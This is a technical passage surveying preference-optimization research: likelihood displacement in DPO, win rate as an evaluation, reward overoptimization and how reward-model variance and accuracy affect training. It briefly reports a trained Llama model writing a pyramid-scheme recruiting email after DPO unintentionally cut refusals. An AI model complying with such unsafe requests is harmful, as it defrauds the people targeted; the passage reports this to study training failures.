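In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Since the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

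After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on the test prompts dropped similarly. After training, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, although the two responses in the training pair for that prompt were nearly identical refusals.

Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss to directly reward a high probability for the chosen answer. The second replaced the original pairs with human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers.

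| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with the fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the fine-tuning term |

Filtering worked better than the fine-tuning term, even though the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability under filtering. A developer who tracked only the chosen log-probability would therefore have picked the less effective remedy.

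The size of the drop in refusals may not carry over to ordinary training. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiment. The human-labelled run used a lower rate than the others, which may explain part of its advantage over plain DPO. Filtering also left only about 18 pairs, and refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the data. Repeating the test with a random subset of the same size as a control would help separate the effect of choosing better pairs from the effect of training on fewer.

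### Pressure on the rejected answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way for probability to leave both answers, which they call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of a token that was already unlikely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step on the scores lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gained about ten percentage points, of which less than one came from the last token and the rest from the two in between.

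Ren and Sutherland prove that pushing down a rejected token lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other token. Tokens in between generally lose probability too, especially when the rejected token is less likely. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and where the two answers first differ, this cancels the effect of the downward push on the other tokens' scores. After that point the answers have different contexts, so the upward push no longer cancels that effect directly. If the chosen answer is like one of the tokens in between, it can lose probability to whatever the model was already likely to produce, including repeated phrases.

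If this account is right, answers from another system should be riskier training data than the model's own, because the model tends to assign them lower probability. But the pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models being trained, so using a model's own answers is not enough to prevent the problem. Online methods such as MO-ODPO should have some added protection because they keep generating new pairs. If an unwanted answer becomes likely, the policy starts to produce it, and the reward models can then give it a low score. The refusal experiment lacked this protection because all its answers were generated before training.

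Recent remedies act at different points in this process:

- *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins. Other answers then lose probability more slowly.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeeze to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and uses a training method that favors flatter regions.
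- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that acts on low-probability tokens. With it, the chosen answers' likelihood stayed about the same throughout DPO training.
- Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, an answer that has fallen to half its reference probability has twice the usual β. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive benchmark results.

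Most of these remedies aim to keep probabilities from falling, but the refusal experiment suggests that this is an imperfect target. Weakening the pressure on rejected answers may also hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that this pressure affects behavior outside the training distribution late in training, and suggests that it may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

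### Whether a falling likelihood is harmful

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall in the probability of the chosen answers is normal. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers resemble samples from the reference model. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(reference, policy), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Suppose half the chosen answers are refusals and half are explanations, and the reference model has learned the same split. A policy that explains 90% of the time has an average log-ratio of −0.51, even if users want explanations.

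Rafailov and colleagues also compared the fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers with win rates on a summarization task. As the chosen answers became less likely, win rates first rose and then declined. They conclude that a fall is not necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement under the standard procedure. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to generalize because two of the remedies in the refusal experiment prevented the drop in refusals while making the chosen answers more likely.

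Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers gain probability. A Reddit post has many good summaries, and a policy can move from one to another without harm. But a policy that moves away from refusing an unsafe request may move toward a fluent answer that complies. Mathematics may be risky for a similar reason. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO tended to worsen mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few answers to such problems are correct.

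The threshold found for summaries is therefore not a safe limit for other tasks. In a steered model, the danger may also depend on the preference setting, because a shift from refusing to explaining could be an improvement when all the weight is on helpfulness but a failure when it is all on harmlessness.

### What to log during training

Developers should log the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers as two separate curves, on both training and held-out pairs. The margin alone cannot distinguish the two columns of the first table. For a steered model, developers should plot separate curves for each objective and preference setting. If the log-probability of chosen refusals falls by 50 at one setting and that of chosen explanations rises by 50 at the other, the average does not change. The largest drops on single tokens are also worth recording, since a few tokens can account for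 much of an answer's change.

These curves show that the pair has lost probability, but they don't show which answers gained it. To find out, developers need to generate text from the same prompts at every checkpoint, at least at the two extreme settings, and check it for failures such as compliance with unsafe requests or repeated phrases. A hundred prompts would be enough to detect a drop in refusals as large as Llama's 41 points, because the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points. Detecting a 5-point drop would take more than 600 prompts.

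Assessing generation quality requires generated samples, even when the chosen answers become more likely. In the left-hand column of the first table, the chosen answer's log-probability rose to −58, but almost all the probability was still on texts that the loss never measured.

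## Win rate as training moves the model from its start

A win rate measures the text that a model generates. The developer has the model and a fixed competitor answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer each time. The win rate is the probability that the model's answer wins:

win rate = average of P(y preferred to y₀), over prompts x, answers y from the policy and answers y₀ from the competitor

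The competitor can be the reference model, another system or a set of existing answers. Suppose judges prefer explaining to refusing 80% of the time, and the competitor does each half the time. If two responses of the same kind count as a tie, worth half a win, an explanation wins 65% of its comparisons and a refusal wins 35%. A policy that explains 90% of the time then has a win rate of 62%. The best possible policy always explains and has a win rate of 65%, so a win rate far below 100% is not necessarily poor.

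### The argument for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. Their proof has two premises.

The preference premise covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the model always gives one answer and its competitor always gives another. It requires the model's score to rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. Without this premise, a model could score well by giving the answer people reject.

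Under the frequency premise, a model that behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time must score 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors. Without this premise, the score could depend heavily on answers the model almost never writes.

Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give one answer, so under the frequency premise every score is an average over single comparisons. Under the preference premise, each comparison contributes h(P), where P is the probability that the model's answer wins and h is some increasing function. If h(P) = P, the score is the ordinary win rate. If h(P) is the log-odds of P and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the score is the model's average reward minus the competitor's. So if people's choices follow Bradley-Terry and the reward model is accurate, the average rewards that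 developers report for steered models are also a form of win rate. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy violate the frequency premise because they weight answers by how often those answers appear in a dataset.

The proof leaves h and the competitor open, and both can change which model looks better. Here are two imaginary models under Bradley-Terry:

| | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
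| Reward of its answers | Always 1 | −1 half the time, 4 half the time |
| Average reward | 1 | 1.5 |
| Win rate against a competitor with reward 0 | 73% | 63% |
| Win rate against a competitor with reward 3 | 12% | 37% |

The steady model beats the weak competitor more often than the uneven model does, but the uneven model has the higher win rate against the strong competitor. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley-Terry every choice of h and competitor leads to the same best policies, which give only the highest-reward answers. Different choices can still rank imperfect models differently, and that ranking is what a developer usually wants to know.

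### What the premises leave out

The formula uses a single preference probability for each comparison, so it treats all judges as one population, but steered models are built for users who disagree. Suppose half the users want frank answers and half want cautious ones, each group prefers its own kind over the other 90% of the time, and the competitor writes both kinds equally often. A model that gives every user the right kind wins 70% of comparisons if the judge shares the user's preference, but only 50% if the developer assigns judges at random. The developer can fix this by treating the preference setting as part of the prompt and matching the judge to it. The model can still do badly at one setting while its average win rate across settings looks good.

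A fixed competitor is also a problem when preferences are circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, then any of the three can look best, depending on the competitor. The Bradley-Terry model rules out circular preferences, but real preferences may not follow it. Zhang and Ranganath discuss methods that train the competitor along with the model, which avoids choosing one in advance.

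The frequency premise also excludes rewards for diversity. A mixture's score is the average of its parts, so a model that writes ten equally good stories for the same prompt scores no higher than one that repeats a single story. For the same reason, the premise excludes measures based on the worst prompt. Disastrous answers to one prompt in a thousand can lower a model's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The theorem is sound, but someone who cares about variety or rare failures has a reason to reject the frequency premise and needs other measures besides win rate.

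### How the loss can improve while win rate falls

The DPO loss is not a form of win rate. On a fixed dataset it breaks the frequency premise, so the loss need not rise when the policy moves probability to bad answers that appear in none of the pairs, as the previous section described.

Fresh pairs remove this cause, but the mismatch remains. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with one prompt and three answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Each pair contains a new answer from the policy and one from the starting model, the loss uses the true preference probabilities, and β is 1.

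| | Starting model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 10% | 60% | 56% |
| Probability of B | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Probability of C | 40% | 33% | 1% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Training that went from Q to P would improve the loss but lower the win rate and move the model slightly further from its start.

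About two thirds of the difference in loss comes from pairs in which both answers are the same. Such a pair always has a loss of 0.693, and Q produces more of them because it still often writes B. Much of the rest comes from Q's overconfidence. In truth, 60% of people prefer B to C. Q's implicit reward implies 97%, while P's implies 15% and so ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Q's average loss on this pair is still higher, at 1.44 against P's 1.22, because the loss penalizes Q's overconfidence more than P's milder but wrong prediction. Win rate depends only on which answers the policy writes, and Q almost never writes C.

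### Training metrics against measured win rates

These examples show that loss and win rate can diverge, but not how often they do. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in the summarization experiments from the previous section. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, using three loss functions (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset after one epoch and at four earlier checkpoints.

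Win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Among the 6.9B models, the runs with weak constraints did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The position of the peak is approximate because there were so few checkpoints. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model and declined almost at once. Models trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, stayed closer to the reference model, and the 6.9B model hardly declined.

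Reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, neither reward accuracy nor the loss predicted win rate. Pooling models of different sizes can therefore make a training metric look useful for choosing checkpoints when it isn't.

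A metric can be informative during part of training even if it doesn't correlate with win rate overall. If accuracy climbs throughout training while win rate climbs and then falls, the overall correlation can be close to zero even though the two rise together at first. Chen and colleagues observed something like this with ranking accuracy. They trained a Pythia 2.8B model with DPO on HH-RLHF for one epoch and had GPT-4 judge 500 answers to training prompts at each checkpoint. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so a developer watching for ordinary overfitting would have seen no warning.

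Chen and colleagues also varied how strongly the reference model enters the loss by multiplying its log-ratio by a coefficient γ. They trained models with nine values of γ, from 0, which removes the reference model, to 2, which doubles its influence. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when γ was large. They suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability that the model gained in pretraining, but they did not test this explanation. Their experiment does not establish a safe limit for other runs, because it covers one dataset and measures distance in weights, which does not translate directly into KL divergence.

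### The overoptimization curve

The rise and fall of win rate resembles an older result from reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the term overoptimization in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). In that paper, training uses a proxy reward, the output of an imperfect reward model, while a gold reward represents true quality. As training continues, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward levels off or falls.

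Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step, so a second reward model can serve as the gold standard. It labels the preference pairs that training starts from and later scores the trained policy's answers. Since this model defines quality within the experiment, researchers can measure the gold reward as often as they like.

Rafailov and colleagues give Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. Writing a and b for its constants, to avoid confusion with β, it is

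R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(policy, reference)

R is the gold reward. The constants depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, which is 0 at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

The gold reward reaches its maximum, b × d, at this distance. For example, with a = 2 and b = 1, the peak is at d = 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4.

Dividing R by its maximum makes both constants disappear. A policy at t times the peak distance has t(1 − log t) of the maximum gain:

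| Distance, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% |

If the curve holds, a developer who stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence still gets 85% of the possible improvement, while one who continues to four times the ideal gets 61%. Stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late when the location of the peak is uncertain.

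DPO's implicit reward can be wrong about unfamiliar answers in the same way as a proxy reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold reward with GPT-4 win rates and found that the curve fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate without favoring this formula over that quadratic. The formula also cannot hold at every distance, because R eventually falls without limit and a win rate cannot go below 0.

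None of these experiments used a steered model, in which each preference setting produces its own distribution of answers and so its own distance from the reference model. The constants may also differ between settings, since putting more weight on harmlessness makes errors in the harmlessness reward matter more. The same checkpoint could then be short of the peak at one setting and past it at another.

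### Importance sampling and newer models

The decline also occurs in models other than Pythia. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarization task for two epochs. With weak regularization (β = 0.01), most of the existing methods they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The same gold reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the test, so the decline can't come from a mismatch between the judge and the labels.

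They blame the way DPO limits drift. For a small margin m, the loss on a pair is approximately

0.693 − m/2 + m²/8

The middle term favors larger margins, and the last term restrains them. If the pairs come from the current policy, this restraint acts in the same direction as the KL penalty. With offline pairs, which come from the reference model or another source, this is true only while the policy is still close to the reference model. Later, the restraint applies mainly to answers the policy no longer generates.

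Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

weight = [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] × [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

This weighting makes old pairs count roughly in proportion to how often the current policy would produce them. In the pair from the earlier sections, the log-probabilities changed by +2 and −5, which gives a weight of e^(−3), or 0.05. If they change by −5 and −12, the weight is about 0.00000004, although the ordinary DPO loss treats the two cases identically. A cap on the weights keeps a few pairs from dominating training.

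Weights usually shrink as training goes on, so the method works much like early stopping. In the weakly regularized runs, the IS-DPO policy settled at a distance d of about 5.5, and its win rate did not decline. χPO, which adds a stricter penalty on drift, also avoided the decline. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the chosen answers 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates were 6.3% for IS-DPO, 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO. IS-DPO's main benefit therefore seems to be stability rather than a much higher peak win rate.

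The weighting discounts pairs that the policy no longer generates, but it does not measure the quality of the new answers that have replaced them. The HH-RLHF results also depend heavily on the judge. A length-corrected version of DPO beat plain DPO by 2 points when scored by a reward model but lost to it by 13 points when scored by GPT-4.

### Better pairs and easier pairs

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues changed the training pairs instead of the loss. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and used a reward model to score several answers to each prompt. This let them vary the quality of the chosen answers separately from the gap between chosen and rejected ones. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

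| Change to the training pairs | Win rate before the change | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, gap stays large | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| Better chosen answers, gap stays small | 21.3% | 28.4% |
| Wider gap, same high-scoring chosen answers | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same slightly lower-scoring chosen answers | 28.4% | 29.2% |

Improving the chosen answers added 7 to 9 points, while making the rejected answers worse added about 1. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from widening the gap between the two, but those comparisons also improved the chosen answers, so the last two rows are the cleaner test.

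This is another reason not to compare losses across datasets. Pairs with a wide gap are presumably easier to tell apart, so a developer could lower the loss and raise reward accuracy just by choosing worse rejected answers. According to these results, users would notice little difference in the model's answers.

In another experiment, the chosen answers stayed fixed while the current policy generated new rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that with a small β this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. If every sample from the policy gets the same weight, the average push on those samples is zero, because raising or lowering them all equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the upward push on the chosen answers remains. With UltraFeedback prompts, this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

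How far such training can raise the win rate depends on where the chosen answers come from. If both answers in every pair come from the starting model, a theorem by Zhang and Ranganath shows that ideal fine-tuning on the chosen ones would reach a win rate against that model of 50% plus twice the variance, across answers, of each answer's average chance of beating another from the same model. Even with perfectly consistent judges, this cannot exceed two thirds, the probability that the better of two random answers beats a third. The limit does not apply to answers from a stronger source, which may partly explain why the quality of the chosen answers matters so much.

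### Does online training close the gap?

The evidence that online training reduces overoptimization is favorable but mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that Tang and others (2024) found overoptimization in both online and offline methods, though the online methods improved more for the same KL divergence and declined less. Differences in the coverage and quality of the offline data did not convincingly explain this advantage.

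Adding a little online data may also help. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their training data with pairs containing the model's own answers, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% worked no better than replacing 10%. With good chosen answers, however, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, fell by about 2 points.

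The main difficulty with fully online training is optimization. Zhang and Ranganath used reinforcement learning to train Pythia 2.8B directly on various forms of win rate, with a KL penalty. They tested 72 settings, combining three choices of h, four values of β, three ways of estimating preferences and two datasets. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and 19 of the 72 were below 50%. In 24 of the settings, the same judge was used for training and testing, and 9 of these still ended below 50%. Those 9 failures came from poor optimization of the right objective, not from a flawed proxy.

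Across the settings in these experiments, a better training loss went with a higher test win rate, and the association was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00008). The p-value does not measure how strong the association was, and losses with different h and β are on different scales. Neither β nor the method of estimating preferences had a statistically significant relationship with win rate. The training loss scores newly generated answers, which probably explains why it was more useful than the offline losses that Rafailov and colleagues tested.

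### Choosing a checkpoint

Offline metrics are most useful early in a run, for comparing checkpoints with the same starting model, data and β. If the loss does not fall or reward accuracy stays at 50%, the developer can tell without generating text that training has probably failed. A rising loss on held-out pairs is a useful warning of overfitting, but the loss can also keep falling after the text stops improving, as it did in the HH-RLHF run. Recording KL divergence is also useful, because the KL divergence at which win rate peaked in one run can suggest where to look for the peak in a similar run.

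Developers should choose between checkpoints by evaluating generated text. Zhang and Ranganath likewise recommend selecting DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. Weakly constrained runs can peak a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so a developer who saves the model only at the end of each epoch may miss its best version. It is sensible to save at least several checkpoints during that first quarter. For a steered model, each checkpoint needs testing at several preference settings, because the one that is best on average may already be declining at one extreme. The prompts and competitor should stay the same throughout.

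Small differences between checkpoints are often noise. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would be about 3.4 points too high on average. The developer should therefore measure the selected checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its win rate.

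## The accuracy of separate reward models

Methods such as MO-ODPO and LambdaMix score the policy's answers with separate reward models. Public benchmarks measure the accuracy of such models. The most accurate model works well for choosing among finished answers, where only the order of the scores matters. Training also depends on the distances between the scores, so a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy.

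### Reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy writes to a prompt.

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and their true values are 0, 1 and 2. One reward model ranks them perfectly but gives them almost the same score. Another has larger distances but puts the two weaker answers in the wrong order. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number (a logit) that sets its probability, and training changes that number in proportion to π(y) × (r(y) − average reward):

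| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Accurate model's score | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Resulting push | −0.0033 | 0 | +0.0033 |
| Flawed model's score | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Resulting push | 0 | −0.33 | +0.33 |

The accurate model gives the best answer a push 100 times smaller than the flawed model does. At the start of training, the policy's average true value rises 50 times faster with the flawed model. The flawed model's error does slow this rise, since scores of 0, 1 and 2 would double the rate, but the tiny distances between the accurate model's scores slow it far more.

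The two variances differ by a factor of 10,000. Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it grows 22-fold in this example, less than the actual slowdown. The theorem covers ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

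With a KL penalty, low reward variance also limits how good the final policy can be. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the best answer only 37% of the time under the accurate reward model, but almost always under the flawed one.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else, a policy that sometimes writes that answer can learn from the scores, but one that almost never writes it gets nearly constant scores and learns very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can therefore be a poor one for another.

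They tested the role of variance by training Pythia 2.8B with six reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the six were ordinary reward models, trained on different mixes of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. The researchers built the sixth from the true reward by keeping its order and shrinking its distances. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so that no model could gain variance just by using larger numbers. These are the correlations with the rise in true reward after one epoch:

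| Property of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The result for the policy's own answers depends heavily on the sixth reward model. Among the five ordinary models, accuracy on those answers rises with variance, from 59% to 66% as variance goes from 0.31 to 0.63, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The sixth has an accuracy of 100% but a variance of only 0.11, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. This is good evidence that low variance can cancel the benefit of accuracy, but not that accuracy usually hurts.

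High reward variance does not guarantee a large gain in true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most. But because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

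### Standardized rewards

The obvious remedy in the worked example is to multiply the accurate model's scores by 100. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes a similar correction automatically. For each prompt, it generates a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of the three answers, this gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under the accurate model and 0, −1.22 and 1.22 under the flawed one. The best answer then gets the same normalized score from both models, and the true value rises twice as fast with the accurate model.

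The common scale in the Pythia experiment doesn't have this effect, because it applies a single factor to all of a reward model's scores, so small differences on individual prompts stay small. The experiment also used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the experiment's results don't resolve the objection.

Under GRPO, low variance no longer means small steps, but it still makes the steps less reliable, because standardization enlarges random errors in the scores along with the real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus a random error, which could come from wording unrelated to quality. If the errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.02, the accurate model scores the middle answer above the best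 one 36% of the time. Errors of that size don't change the flawed model's ranking.

Standardizing scores within a group can turn a trivial difference into a strong training signal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that if seven of eight answers have the same score and the eighth is slightly better, the eighth gets a standardized score of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error of the standardized gradient estimate is inversely proportional to reward variance, so halving the variance doubles the minimum error if nothing else changes.

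Standardization can also erase useful differences. Adding a fourth answer with a score of 1 to the accurate model's group shrinks the gap between the original best and worst answers from 2.45 to 0.05. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyzes this effect of outliers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that a group provides no useful signal if all its answers have the same score. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardizing a group of two answers preserves only the sign of their difference. The policy then learns as much from a negligible improvement as from a large one.

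Some later methods drop the division for reasons like these. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes one such variant, in which the scale of the rewards matters again. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, but had little effect when they were sparse and free of noise.

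### Errors that speed up training

The flawed model's error slowed learning in the example, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors speed it up. Suppose the policy writes the worst answer 30% of the time, the middle one 69% and the best one 1%. If training uses the true values as rewards, the average reward is 0.71. The push is 0.20 on the middle answer but only 0.013 on the best one, because the best answer is rare. The policy shifts toward the middle answer, and the best one loses probability at first. If a reward model wrongly scores the middle answer 0, only the best answer gets a positive push.

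Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough. Standardization does not solve this problem, because it divides the updates from all answers by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. The proof assumes a simple policy and a single prompt, and the size of the effect depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the answers are.

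They used this theory to adjust the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answer still scores below the policy's average reward, because such an answer usually doesn't gain probability. They compared both measures across 13 reward models, each used to train four policies. The harm-aware version typically predicted the rise in true reward better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings.

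### Benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy

In other studies, the relationship between accuracy and results ranged from weak to strong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write a rationale before choosing between two answers.

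| Study | Reward models | Policy | Use of the scores | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Picking the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO training | Low |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
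| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Picking the best of 16 answers | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | PPO training | 0.37 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is another reinforcement learning algorithm. Shang et al. and Ma et al. report rank correlations, while the other figures are Pearson correlations, so small differences between rows mean little.

How the scores are used explains much of the contrast within RewardBench 2. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The policy does not change, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the choice. If the policy in the three-answer example writes two answers per prompt, picking with the accurate model, which trained the policy so slowly, gives an average true value of 1.44, against 1.22 with the flawed one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly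 accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection.

In PPO training, the benchmark was useful for identifying weak reward models but not for ranking the decent ones. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced policies close to that DPO model. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which probably hides some differences in how much the policies later declined through overoptimization.

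That pattern held only when the reward model matched the policy. Results dropped significantly when the developers used a reward model built from a Llama Instruct model to train a Tulu policy, and even reward models at the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished model. Differences in reward variance might explain why the match with the policy matters, since a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly.

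A mismatch between the benchmark's answers and the policy's answers may also have weakened the results of Ma and colleagues. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the benchmark's answer pairs, in which both answers were generally good but only one met the user's particular wishes. The policy had just 0.5 billion parameters, so its answers probably differed much more in basic quality. But different prompts cannot fully explain low correlations, because Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set and still found a weak relationship.

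### How much one reward model can matter

With only six or seven reward models, a single exception can greatly change the correlation. In *Personalized RewardBench*, internlm2-1.8b was the least accurate reward model but came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the rank correlations calculated from the published scores rise to 0.7 for best-of-16 and 0.9 for PPO. Excluding a model after seeing the results is not a valid way to defend the benchmark, but the increase shows how heavily the result depends on one model. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the published values of 0.26 and 0.37 are far below that.

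The PPO runs in that study also had no KL penalty. Training with two of the six reward models lowered the policy's average score. Training with another produced a policy that scored 36% in one subject area and 2% in another. These results suggest that training was unstable, which would be hard to predict from benchmark accuracy.

Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B chose the right answer on the HelpSteer3 benchmark 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. Yet the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse during training, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The two reward models differed more in their rationales, which did not match the reference explanation for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

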